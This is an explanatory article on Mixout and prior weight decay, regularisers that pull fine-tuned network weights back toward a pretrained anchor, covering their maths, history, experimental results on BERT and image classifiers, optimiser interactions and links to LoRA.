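# Mixout and prior weight decay: regularisers that pull fine-tuned weights back toward an earlier model

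## What goes wrong when a trained model is fine-tuned, and why pull it back?

Mixout and prior weight decay keep a neural network close to an earlier version of itself during further training. Both are regularisers, additions to a training procedure that limit what the network can learn, usually so that it does better on data outside its training set. They are used in fine-tuning, where a developer further trains a network that has already learned from a large body of general data, using a smaller and more specific set.

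A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. BERT-large, a 2018 Google language model used in many experiments on both methods, has 340 million of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. At each gradient step, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. A run may take a few hundred steps or many millions. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at some point during the run.

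In pretraining, the long first training run, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in ordinary text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained checkpoint. To turn BERT into a classifier, developers replace its original output layer with a new one that has random weights, then train the whole model (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, 2020).

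Drift is the distance ‖w − u‖ between the current weights w and the pretrained weights u, which serve as the anchor. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Drift is zero when fine-tuning begins, and the network needs some drift to learn the new task, but the new task's loss has no term that penalises it. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) point out in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* that ordinary fine-tuning retains old knowledge only by starting from the old weights and stopping early.

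### Overfitting, instability and forgetting

A network overfits when it learns chance features of its training set and so does worse on new examples. Wiese, Weissenborn and Neves (2017), in *Neural Domain Adaptation for Biomedical Question Answering*, took a network trained on about 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it on a biomedical set with fewer than 900 questions of the kinds they studied. When they added inputs that marked medical terms, its score on single-answer questions fell from 24.6% to 23.3%, although the extra information should have helped. They suggested overfitting as the cause, because most of the new inputs were active only during fine-tuning on the small biomedical set, but they did not test this.

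Fine-tuning is unstable when runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, give very different results. In BERT fine-tuning, the seed sets, among other things, the initial values of the new output layer and the order of the examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on RTE, a small dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. With the optimiser then in common use, 48% of the runs failed, ending below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Training loss was also worse with that optimiser, which Zhang and colleagues read as underfitting, meaning that the failed models had not learned even their own training examples.

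The random seed still matters when fine-tuning newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model was fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, and its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance between training runs was about twice what the usual error bar covers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) looked for a seed that reliably gives better results, with the popular choice of 42 in mind, and found no pattern.

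Forgetting is the loss, through fine-tuning, of performance that the earlier model had on other tasks or data. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes the severe form, catastrophic forgetting, to changes that training on task B makes to the weights that mattered for task A. "Forgetting" can mean that a model has stopped doing something or that it has lost the means to do it, and an experiment in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows both. A small language model was pretrained on passages in English or French, chosen at random, and then fine-tuned on English alone. Its rate of producing French collapsed well before the hundredth step, but for a time it picked French up again at once when French returned to the training data. Its internal representations of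 French decayed only after about a hundred steps, and from then on relearning was much slower.

Researchers try the same remedy for all of these problems, which is to keep w near u. This gives the network fewer ways to fit noise in a small dataset, and the weights behind its old abilities change less. Wiese and colleagues did not care about the old task and tried measures against forgetting only to prevent overfitting. The link to instability is looser. A run that stays near a working model might be less likely to produce a useless one, but if the optimiser is at fault, repairing it is the more direct solution. Success against one of these problems is therefore weak evidence about the others.

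### Why the usual regularisers pull the wrong way

Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. It is still standard for large language models. OLMo 2, an open model, applies it to every weight except those in the table that turns words into numbers, according to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026). Zero is a sensible target for a network trained from scratch, because the random starting weights are already close to it.

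A pretrained network's weights hold what it learned in pretraining, and they usually lie far from zero. Li and colleagues call the standard practice inconsistent because the developer starts from these weights for their value, then adds a penalty that pulls the network away from them and toward zero.

Dropout has the same bias, though less obviously. At each training step it switches off randomly chosen neurons, the units that make up a layer, and scales up the rest to compensate. Switching off a neuron amounts to setting its outgoing weights to zero for that step. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, argue that dropout therefore acts like a penalty on distance from zero. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have, so they also ran an experiment with a small network, pretrained on one set of handwritten digits and fine-tuned on another.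 The higher the dropout probability, the further the weights ended from their pretrained values.

Ordinary weight decay does pull weights in the wrong direction, but this matters very little in a short run. A common recipe for BERT uses a decay strength of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.00002. Where decay acts directly on the weights, each step shrinks them by at most the product of these numbers, two parts in ten million. Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes fewer than a thousand steps, so the total shrinkage is below 0.02%.

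Over long runs, the choice between decaying weights toward zero and pulling them toward the pretrained weights u can determine whether a model retains what it learned in pretraining. Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers (the standard language-model architecture) on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted half of the grammar's rules, and fine-tuned on what was left for up to ten million steps. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. A simple classifier applied to their internal states could still recognise those rules for orders of magnitude longer, until random noise in the updates had moved the weights far enough from u. Decay toward zero made this loss happen sooner whenever it was strong enough to act before the noise did. A pull toward u delayed the loss, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run.

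Neither kind of decay changed how quickly the models stopped *producing* the deleted rules. The weights had to drift only slightly for this to happen, and the gradient from the new data easily held them there against the decay's pull. This is a serious limit on such methods, which may preserve an ability inside a network whose outputs no longer show it.

### The two remedies

Prior weight decay works like ordinary weight decay, but it pulls weights toward their values in the anchor instead of toward zero. At each step, it moves every weight a small fraction of the way back, so the pull is stronger on weights that are further from their anchor values. A setting, λ, controls the strength of the pull. When λ is zero, the method is plain fine-tuning, and when λ is very high, the weights barely move from the anchor. A new output layer has no pretrained values to return to, so Li and colleagues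 shrink its weights toward zero.

Mixout modifies dropout in the same way that prior weight decay modifies weight decay, by using the anchor in place of zero. At each training step, it randomly replaces weights with their anchor values, each with mix probability p, and rescales the rest so that the average is unchanged. Lee and colleagues use a version that selects whole neurons and replaces all the outgoing weights of each selected neuron together. The network therefore has to learn the new task while a changing part of it is still the old model.

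### Where the idea came from

Statisticians have long known that pulling noisy estimates toward a well-chosen point can make them more accurate overall. Li and colleagues trace the practice to Stein shrinkage.

*Adaptation of Maximum Entropy Capitalizer* (Chelba and Acero, 2004) is an early case in language processing. It adapted a program that restored capital letters to text, trained on 20 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, to broadcast news, using between 25,000 and 73,000 words of the new material. The method also explains the term "prior", which in Bayesian statistics means a description of which values are plausible before the data come in. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and Chelba and Acero centred theirs on the old model's weights. Errors fell from 1.8% to 1.4% on ABC broadcasts and from 2.2% to 1.4% on a set from CNN and NPR. The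 width of the prior set the strength of the pull. With a very narrow prior, the model hardly changed and accuracy stayed near 98.0%. With a wide one, accuracy reached 99.6% on the training text but 98.6% on held-out text, a gap that shows some overfitting, though the looser pull was still the better choice. Pulling the weights toward the old model did not guarantee good results on other sources. The version adapted to CNN and NPR had an error rate of 2.4% on ABC, compared with 1.8% for the unadapted model.

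Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, a paper first published in 2007, observed that any learning algorithm that penalises the weights' distance from zero can instead penalise their distance from an earlier model's weights. He compared this "PRIOR model" with his own method, which gives the learner separate general and domain-specific copies of each input feature. His method did best on most tasks, and the PRIOR model usually came second. On eight sections of one corpus, however, training on the old and new data together beat the PRIOR model every time, and mixing in old data has remained a competing approach since.

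Those early models were much simpler than neural networks. Each weight belonged to a fixed, named feature, such as "the current word is *primetime*", so staying near the old weights meant keeping similar rules. In a deep network, as Li and colleagues stress, the weights build the features themselves. It is therefore harder to say whether staying near the old weights still keeps the rules similar.

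Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises each weight for moving away from its old value, and the penalty is stronger for weights that mattered more to the old task. They varied the strength because an equal penalty on every weight, as in prior weight decay, protected the first task in their digit experiments but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that the method caused much less forgetting than plain training, though it learned new tasks slightly less well.

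In 2017, Wiese and colleagues tried a penalty that pulls all weights back with equal strength and wrote that the technique "does not help at all", although Lee and colleagues later cited them as having shown it to be effective. Grachten and Chacón (2017), in *Strategies for Conceptual Change in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the penalty on image networks but restarted training from random weights. By Li and colleagues' account, they found that it behaved much like learning from scratch. Li and colleagues used the pretrained weights as both the starting point and the target, and recommended this method as the standard baseline for fine-tuning image classifiers. Lee and colleagues posted *Mixout* in 2019, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. Barone and colleagues had already tried a special case of mixout, called "tuneout", in machine translation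 in 2017.

Unlike mixout, prior weight decay has several names, partly because researchers in different fields arrived at it separately. *Model Adaptation* (2025), for instance, introduces it as a way to stabilise an image classifier when its original training data are no longer available, and notes that it becomes ordinary weight decay when the anchor is zero.

| Name | Where it appears | Setting |
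|---|---|---|
| PRIOR model | Daumé | labelling words in text |
| L2 weight regularization | Wiese and colleagues | question answering |
| L2-SP ("starting point") | Li and colleagues | image classification |
| wdecay(w_pre) | Lee and colleagues | fine-tuning BERT |
| pre-trained weight decay | Zhang and colleagues | fine-tuning BERT |
| weight regularization | *Model Adaptation* | adapting image classifiers |

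The penalty is also commonly called L2-init in work on continual learning, where the anchor is usually the network's random starting weights. The same name can also refer to different penalties. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) uses L2-SP for a penalty other than the plain squared distance over all the weights, and describes that choice as crucial to its good results.

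## How does decaying weights toward a reference checkpoint work?

Prior weight decay changes the quantity that training minimises. If L(w) is the new task's loss, the training program minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖²

instead of L(w) alone, where u is the anchor and λ the strength of the pull. The added penalty is zero at the anchor and grows with the square of the drift, so doubling the drift quadruples the penalty.

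The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The penalty adds λ(w − u) to it. Take a weight with an anchor value of 2 and a current value of 2.5. With λ = 0.1 the extra term is 0.05, which pushes the weight down toward 2. At a current value of 3, the push would be twice as strong. If g is the gradient of L and η is the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent becomes

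w ← w − ηg − ηλ(w − u)

The last term moves every weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its anchor value.

Li and colleagues mention that the penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gives high probability to the correct answers. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights maximise the likelihood times the prior, or equivalently minimise the sum of their negative logarithms. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on u, with variance σ² for every weight, adds ‖w − u‖²/(2σ²) to this sum, which is the penalty with λ = 1/σ². Many training programs average the loss over the n training examples instead of summing it, in which case λ = 1/(nσ²).

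For RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, λ = 0.01 corresponds to σ = 0.2. This is a wide prior for a single weight, since Lee and colleagues drew the starting weights of BERT's new output layer from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of only 0.02. But the penalty sums over 340 million weights, so it can still be large when each weight moves only slightly.

A new output layer has no earlier weights to be pulled toward, so Li and colleagues penalise its squared size separately, with the term (β/2)‖w_new‖². They chose β by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data, and 0.01 worked best every time. Lee and colleagues left BERT's new output layer unregularised in their main experiments. A third option is to pull the new layer toward its own random starting values.

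### Where the weights settle

A one-weight example shows what the penalty does to the solution. Suppose the new task's loss is a bowl, (h/2)(w − a)², with its lowest point at a. The curvature h measures how steep the bowl is. With the penalty added, the total slope is h(w − a) + λ(w − u), and it is zero at

w = (ha + λu)/(h + λ)

The solution is a weighted average of the new task's optimum, a, and the anchor, u. It lies a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way from u to a.

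Let u = 2, a = 4 and λ = 1. In a steep direction with h = 9, the weight settles at 3.8, 90% of the way from u to a. In a flat direction with h = 0.25, it settles at 2.4, only 20% of the way. Stopping 1.6 short of the optimum raises the loss by 0.32 in the flat direction, but would raise it by 11.5 in the steep one. Weights therefore stay closest to the anchor in flat directions, where moving them reduces the loss on the new data only slightly.

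Ordinary weight decay replaces u with zero in the formula. The steep weight changes little, settling at 3.6. The flat weight settles at 0.8, below both its pretrained value of 2 and the new optimum of 4.

Li and colleagues extend the one-weight formula to many weights. Near its minimum, a smooth loss looks like a bowl whose curvature differs along a set of perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives), and the formula holds separately along each one. Li and colleagues call their assumptions highly simplifying, and a real network's loss may look like a single bowl only over short distances. Mixout differs on the same bowl because it pulls the weights back by the same fraction along steep and flat directions.

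The curvature in the formula is that of the *new* task's loss. If a direction matters to the old task but the new task's loss is flat along it, the penalty keeps the weights close to the reference checkpoint. If both losses are steep along it, the weights move almost all the way to the new task's optimum, as with the weight that settled at 3.8. Prior weight decay therefore protects the old task least where the two tasks conflict.

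A short training run has a similar effect without any penalty. In T steps, plain gradient descent from u covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^T of the distance. With η = 0.1 and T = 10, the steep weight covers almost all of it and the flat weight covers 22%, close to the 20% it covered under the penalty. As a rule of thumb, stopping after T steps resembles a penalty of strength 1/(ηT). A much weaker penalty adds little to the effect of stopping early.

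### Other ways to penalise drift

The squared penalty shrinks drift but almost never removes it. Li and colleagues also tried an L1 version, λ Σ|wᵢ − uᵢ|, whose pull has the same strength at any distance from the anchor, so it can keep some weights exactly at the anchor while others move. In the example above, the steep weight would settle at 3.89. The flat weight would stay at exactly 2, because the new task's slope at the anchor, 0.5, is weaker than the penalty's pull of 1.

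Li and colleagues applied the same principle to groups of weights, with each group containing all the weights that feed one channel of an image network. They penalised the unsquared distance of each group from its anchor values, so a whole feature detector tends either to stay as it was or to change.

Elastic weight consolidation, the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, keeps the squares but gives each weight its own strength:

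(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − uᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how much the old model's predictions depend on that weight. The developer estimates it by running the old model on inputs from the old task and calculating the slope of each possible output's log-probability with respect to the weight. Fᵢ is the average of the squared slopes, with each output counted in proportion to its probability under the model. Someone who downloads a pretrained model may not have those inputs.

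With Fisher weighting, the one-weight solution becomes (ha + λFu)/(h + λF). If the steep weight also mattered greatly to the old task, with F = 9, it would settle at 3.0, halfway between the two optima. If the flat weight hardly mattered to the old task, with F = 0.01, it would move to 3.92. Plain prior weight decay puts the steep weight at 3.8 and the flat weight at 2.4, however much they mattered to the old task.

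### Tests on image classifiers

Li and colleagues compared these penalties on ResNet, a widely used image network. They started from a version pretrained to recognise either objects in ImageNet images or scenes in Places 365 images. They then fine-tuned it to classify indoor scenes (MIT Indoors 67), dog breeds (Stanford Dogs 120) or general objects (Caltech 256, with 30 or 60 training images per class). Each run took 9,000 steps, and they repeated the best configuration of each method five times.

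The table gives the average accuracy on the new task and how many percentage points the network lost on its original task when the original output layer was put back without retraining. The network was first trained on Places 365 for Indoors and on ImageNet for the rest.

| New task | Ordinary decay | Prior decay | Fisher-weighted | Old-task loss, ordinary | Old-task loss, prior | Old-task loss, Fisher |
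|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 79.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dogs | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech, 30 per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech, 60 per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Prior weight decay beat ordinary decay on every new task, even when the source was a poor match, such as when a network trained on scenes was fine-tuned to recognise dog breeds. On Caltech the gain was larger with less data, at 2.0 points with 30 images per class and 1.1 with 60. The gains were smaller on Cityscapes, where the network labels every pixel of a street photograph. The overlap score rose from 68.1 to 68.7 for ResNet and from 72.0 to 73.2 for a more specialised network.

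Fisher weighting did not help on the new tasks, although Li and colleagues had expected it to. They suggest that it failed because it favours weights that matter to the old task. It reduced the loss on the old task by only about half a point more than the plain penalty did, so they recommended the plain penalty. The L1 and grouped penalties did worse, and with a Places source they fell below ordinary decay on the larger Caltech set. Gradient descent handles these penalties badly because their slope jumps at the anchor, where training starts.

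Li and colleagues also measured how well each unit's activity before fine-tuning predicted its activity afterward, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With prior weight decay, the match was close to 1 in the first layers and still about 0.6 in the deepest. With ordinary weight decay, important changes appeared even in the first layers. Freezing the early layers improved ordinary fine-tuning considerably, but no choice of frozen layers beat applying prior weight decay to the whole network.

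The training settings help to explain these large effects. Li and colleagues used initial learning rates between 0.005 and 0.02 and cut them tenfold after 6,000 steps. With the middle value of 0.01, the learning rates sum to 63 over the run. Their optimiser also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and here multiplies the total effect by about ten. At λ = 0.01, one of the strengths they tried, decay would remove more than 99% of any displacement that the new task's gradient did not maintain.

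At that strength, the choice of target matters a lot. Ordinary decay would drive toward zero every weight that the new task did not support, which could account for much of the 24-point loss on Places. Part of the difference between the two methods may therefore be damage from ordinary decay. The accuracy comparison does not include fine-tuning without decay, so it cannot separate this damage from the benefit of the pull toward u.

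### Coupled and decoupled decay

Li and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, where adding a penalty to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. The two differ under Adam and its variants, which are usually used to train language models.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It moves the weight by roughly η·m/√v. Dividing by √v cancels the gradient's size, so weights with large gradients and weights with tiny ones move by similar amounts. A developer can add the pull toward the reference checkpoint before or after this rescaling.

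- **Coupled:** compute m and v from ∇L(w) + λ(w − u), then set w ← w − η·m/√v.
- **Decoupled:** compute m and v from ∇L(w) alone, then set w ← w − η·m/√v − ηλ(w − u).

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proved that when an optimiser scales updates differently for different weights, no setting of the coupled penalty reproduces decoupled decay. The proof is for decay toward zero, but the same argument applies to any fixed target. With the coupled penalty, Adam divides the pull on each weight by the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with large gradients are pulled back less.

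A λ that has a negligible effect under decoupled decay can have a strong one under coupled decay. If two weights have each drifted 0.001 from the anchor and λ = 0.01, the penalty's gradient is 0.00001 for both, and decoupled decay moves each weight back by 0.00001η per step. If the first weight's loss gradients are typically around 0.001, coupled decay pulls it back by about 0.01η, a thousand times as much. If the second weight's loss gradients are around 0.00001, coupled decay pulls it back by about 0.7η, some 70,000 times as much as decoupled decay does.

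Decoupling also changes the quadratic solution. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that if the optimiser's rescaling were fixed, decoupled decay would act like a penalty that scales each weight's squared distance in proportion to its typical gradient size. The pull is then stronger in directions with large gradients, which narrows the gap between steep and flat directions. Adam's rescaling changes at every step, so this result is only a guide to how Adam behaves.

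"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" reports that, on image classifiers, decoupled decay lowered Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms and made the best λ depend less on the learning rate. The experiments trained networks from scratch with decay toward zero, so they do not establish whether decoupled decay is also better when weights are pulled toward an anchor.

### How strong is the pull in practice?

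The strength of decoupled decay follows from simple arithmetic. At each step it multiplies the existing drift by 1 − ηλ. Over a whole run, the share it removes from a displacement made at the start is about

1 − exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates)

The common recipe for fine-tuning BERT on RTE uses batches of 32 and goes through the 2,500 examples three times, which takes about 235 steps. Even if the learning rate stayed at its peak of 0.00002, its sum over those steps would be only 0.0047.

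| λ | Share of an initial displacement removed | Where this strength appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0047% | lowest value in Lee and colleagues |
| 0.10 | 0.047% | highest value in Lee and colleagues |
| 1 | 0.47% | highest value in Zhang and colleagues |
| 147 | 50% | needed to halve it |

Even these figures overstate the decay's effect. The recipe raises the learning rate from zero over the first tenth of the run and then lowers it back to zero, so the average is half the peak. This halves the small percentages and doubles the λ needed to remove half the displacement, to nearly 300. Drift also builds up during the run, so decay has less time to act on later movements. Halving a drift that grows steadily would take a λ of about 340 at a constant learning rate, or 680 with the recipe's schedule. The calculation assumes that the steps driven by the loss stay the same, which is reasonable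 when the pull is this weak.

It also assumes that the program multiplies λ by the learning rate. Some software does not, so a published value of λ means very little unless the convention is also given. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula, the weights shrink by the fraction λ itself at each step. MosaicML's (2022) training library includes an optimiser of this kind, which prints a warning when a user sets λ to 0.001 or more. Under that convention, λ = 0.01 at a constant learning rate would remove 91% of an initial displacement over 235 steps, instead of 0.0047%.

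In their BERT study, Zhang and colleagues appear to have used decoupled decay scaled by the learning rate. Their pseudocode lists λ as "decoupled weight decay", and they trained with the AdamW optimiser from PyTorch, a standard programming library, which scales the decay by the learning rate. Their released code has a separate script for the pull toward pretrained weights and an option for the same optimiser. One sentence in their paper describes subtracting λw at each step and doesn't mention the learning rate. If the pull toward pretrained weights literally worked that way, their highest setting, λ = 1, would send every weight back to its pretrained value at each step, which would be a strange setting to include in a search.

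It is unclear whether Lee and colleagues used coupled or decoupled decay. Their paper defines the method as a penalty added to the loss, which is the coupled form. But they built on the library documented in Hugging Face's *Source code for pytorch_transformers.optimization*, where Adam's decay is decoupled and its developers warn in a comment against adding squared weights to the loss. That library decays weights toward zero, so Lee and colleagues would have had to add the pull toward the reference checkpoint themselves. The public Mixout code does not settle this, because bloodwass's guide, *Implementation of Mixout with PyTorch*, covers only Mixout.

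If Lee and colleagues used the coupled form, their penalty may have pulled weights back strongly. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a weight pushed in one direction throughout the run would drift by about 0.0024. At λ = 0.10, the penalty's gradient on that weight would reach 0.00024. Zhang and colleagues capped the length of the whole gradient at 1, which limits the typical gradient to at most 0.00005 per weight in a model with 340 million weights. If Lee and colleagues used a similar cap, the penalty's gradient could exceed the loss's gradient for the weights that drifted furthest.

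If the experiments used the decoupled form, the four strengths from λ = 0.01 to 0.10 were practically the same treatment, and the results would differ mostly by chance. Consistent with this, the average scores rise and fall in no clear order as λ increases.

Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from prior weight decay. Their decay was probably decoupled and scaled, in which case even their strongest setting removed less than half a percent of the drift, and we can learn little about the method from their result. A fair test on this recipe would need values of λ in the tens or hundreds.

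Longer runs need a smaller λ. If fine-tuning takes 10,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.00001, the learning rates sum to 0.1, and λ = 7 is enough to halve an early displacement. Decay had far more time to act in the ten-million-step runs of Luo and colleagues, where it did preserve old knowledge. It is better to calculate λ from the share of drift to be removed than to copy the customary 0.01 from ordinary weight decay.

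### The cost of keeping the anchor, and the case of LoRA

The pull adds little computation. Li and colleagues put the increase at under 1% of the operations in a training step for the 101-layer ResNet, and there is none after training ends. The pull has a larger effect on memory, because the program must keep the anchor u available throughout training. At the usual four bytes each, BERT-large's 340 million weights take up about 1.4 gigabytes. Adam training already stores the weights, their gradients and two running averages, so a full copy of the anchor adds about a quarter. For a model with 7 billion weights, a copy at two bytes per weight takes 14 gigabytes.

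A short public implementation by crowsonkb, a programmer on GitHub, uses extra memory to store a copy of each set of weights, made the first time the optimiser updates them. This copy is the anchor. At every later step, the optimiser moves the current weights a fraction ηλ of the way toward the anchor, then applies Adam's usual update. If the whole model uses a single setting, a new output layer is therefore pulled toward its random starting values. If a developer restarts an interrupted run without restoring the optimiser's saved state, the partly trained weights become the anchor.

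LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids the extra copy. It is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

When BA is zero, the model is the base model. Ordinary weight decay shrinks B and A toward zero, so it already pulls the combined weights toward W₀. The usual objection to ordinary decay, that it pulls weights toward zero instead of toward the base model, therefore does not apply here.

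However, this pull differs from that of the squared penalty. Consider a single weight whose update δ is the product of two trained numbers, b and c. Ordinary decay corresponds to the penalty (λ/2)(b² + c²). For a given δ, this penalty is smallest when b and c are equal in size, where it equals λ|δ|, so a squared penalty on the two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product. With this L1 penalty, the steep weight in the earlier example would settle at 3.89, while the flat one would stay at its base value of 2.

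For whole matrices, the same reasoning gives a penalty of λ times the nuclear norm of the update. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a size called its singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of these sizes. Prior weight decay on the full matrix instead penalises the sum of their squares. Decay on the LoRA factors therefore tends to eliminate weak patterns and keep a few strong ones, while prior weight decay shrinks them all more smoothly. Decaying the factors is exactly equivalent to the nuclear norm penalty if the decay is added to the loss as a penalty and training reaches the minimum, but only approximately equivalent with decoupled decay under Adam.

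The same strength calculation applies, except that decoupled decay shrinks both factors at each step, so their product shrinks about twice as fast. With a learning rate of 0.0002, λ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, decay would still remove only about 0.4% of an early update.

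## How does Mixout work?

Mixout changes the weights the network uses to compute its outputs during training, instead of adding a penalty to the loss as prior weight decay does. The training program keeps the weights it is training, w, and a frozen copy of the anchor, u. At each step it randomly mixes w and u into a temporary set of weights, runs the network with that mixture, and uses the resulting gradient to update w.

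### One training step

With mix probability p, a step goes as follows.

1. The program draws a random mask M. For each weight, M is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p.
2. Where M is 0, the program takes the anchor value, and where M is 1, it takes the current value. It then subtracts pu from the result and divides by 1 − p.
3. It runs a batch of examples through the network with these mixed weights and computes the loss.
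4. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Every weight that the mask replaced gets a gradient of exactly zero, because the network did not use its current value on this step.
5. The optimiser updates w. The program discards the mixture and draws a new mask for the next batch.

Lee and colleagues write the mixed weights as

Φ = ((1 − M)u + Mw − pu) / (1 − p)

The terms in u add up to (1 − p)u − Mu, so the formula simplifies to

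Φ = u + M(w − u)/(1 − p)

The difference w − u is how far a weight has drifted from its anchor value u. In this form, Mixout applies dropout to the drift. At each step, it cancels the drift of some weights and enlarges the drift of the others, while the anchor values stay fixed.

The machine-translation method "tuneout" used the simpler form from the start. In *Regularization techniques for fine-tuning in neural machine translation*, Miceli Barone, Haddow and colleagues (2017) trained a matrix of differences from the old model, starting at zero, and applied ordinary dropout to it. For English-to-German, they used a dropout rate of 80% on most difference matrices, and the translations were slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning (30.78 against 31.20 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations). For English-to-Russian, they used a rate of 11%, and the small gain was not statistically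 significant.

After training, the developer deploys w without a mask and no longer needs u. This works because the value the network uses for each weight during training equals w on average. For example, if a weight started at u = 1.0 and is now w = 1.4, with p = 0.8, the network uses 1.0 with probability 0.8 and 1.0 + 0.4/0.2 = 3.0 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.4.

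At each training step, the network uses either the old value or the old value plus five times the drift, never 1.4 itself. Descriptions of Mixout as "swapping" weights omit this enlargement of the drift, which makes the method much more disruptive than the word suggests.

### Why the formula subtracts pu

Dropout also divides by 1 − p to keep the average right, but it needs no subtraction because u = 0 makes the term pu zero. The Mixout formula then becomes Mw/(1 − p), which is dropout.

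Unless the anchor is zero, the average is wrong without the subtraction. In the example, dividing by 0.2 without subtracting pu would give 5.0 or 7.0, with an average of 5.4. Even before the first update, when w still equals u, every weight would be five times too large. The main Mixout formula in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) omits the subtraction, so code that copies it as printed would have this error.

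Another easy mistake in code is to leave out the subtraction and division, as Roller's short program *Example of mixout on generic modules* did at first. The network then trained with a weight of either 1.0 or 1.4, which averaged 1.08. After training it used 1.4, which is five times as far from 1.0 as that average. Cheolhyoung Lee pointed out the error, and Roller corrected the program in February 2020.

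A developer can also leave the mixture unscaled during training and correct the weights at the end. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that deploys the average, u + (1 − p)(w − u). In the example, this would be 1.08, the same as the average during training.

### Masking neurons or single weights

Lee and colleagues use the name Mixout only for the version that masks whole neurons, with one mask value for all of a neuron's outgoing weights. When each weight has its own mask value, they call the method mixconnect, after dropconnect, the matching variant of dropout. As bloodwass notes, Roller's program implements mixconnect.

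Dropout switches a selected neuron off. In Mixout, the neuron stays on and the next layer receives its output through the old connections. A layer with inputs x, anchor matrix U and current matrix W computes

Ux + (W − U)(M ∘ x)/(1 − p)

where M ∘ x means that the mask sets some inputs to zero. The first product always uses every input.

Many developers who fine-tune with LoRA already use this calculation. LoRA computes W₀x + BAx, and the usual software offers a dropout setting that acts only on the x in BAx. Since BA is the difference from the base model, this is Mixout with the base weights as anchor, masked by neuron. Here too, LoRA avoids the extra copy of the weights. Unlike in Lee and colleagues' method, the mask varies within a batch. Developers also usually choose a p of 0.05 or 0.1, whereas Lee and colleagues mostly used 0.7 to 0.9 on BERT.

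Lee and colleagues applied Mixout to BERT wherever the standard recipe applies dropout, except in the new output layer. They did not apply it to the layers that rescale activations, which the standard recipe also skips.

### Adam takes smaller steps under Mixout

When Mixout replaces a weight, that weight's gradient is zero for that step. Plain gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged, but Adam still moves it because Adam uses a running average of past gradients. Descriptions of Mixout that call replaced weights frozen for that step are therefore wrong for Adam.

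A larger consequence of Adam's rescaling is that Mixout shrinks the average step. If a weight's gradient would be g at every step without Mixout, then with Mixout it is g/(1 − p) on a fraction 1 − p of the steps and zero on the rest. The running average of the gradient is still about g, but the running average of its square rises to g²/(1 − p). Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, so the average step shrinks to √(1 − p) times its usual size, which is 55% at p = 0.7, 45% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9.

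This calculation ignores any effect of the mixing on g, but it suggests that Mixout under Adam works partly as a lower learning rate. Roller's program includes a test that trains a tiny network for ten steps with Adam, once without Mixout and once with p = 0.5, and compares how far the weights have moved. The example output is consistent with the calculation: the squared drift of the two weight matrices was 46% and 48% lower with Mixout, and smaller steps alone would give a 50% reduction. After ten steps, the drift was probably too small for any pull toward the anchor to matter. The reductions for the bias terms varied more, at 70% and 42%, and all these results come from a single run.

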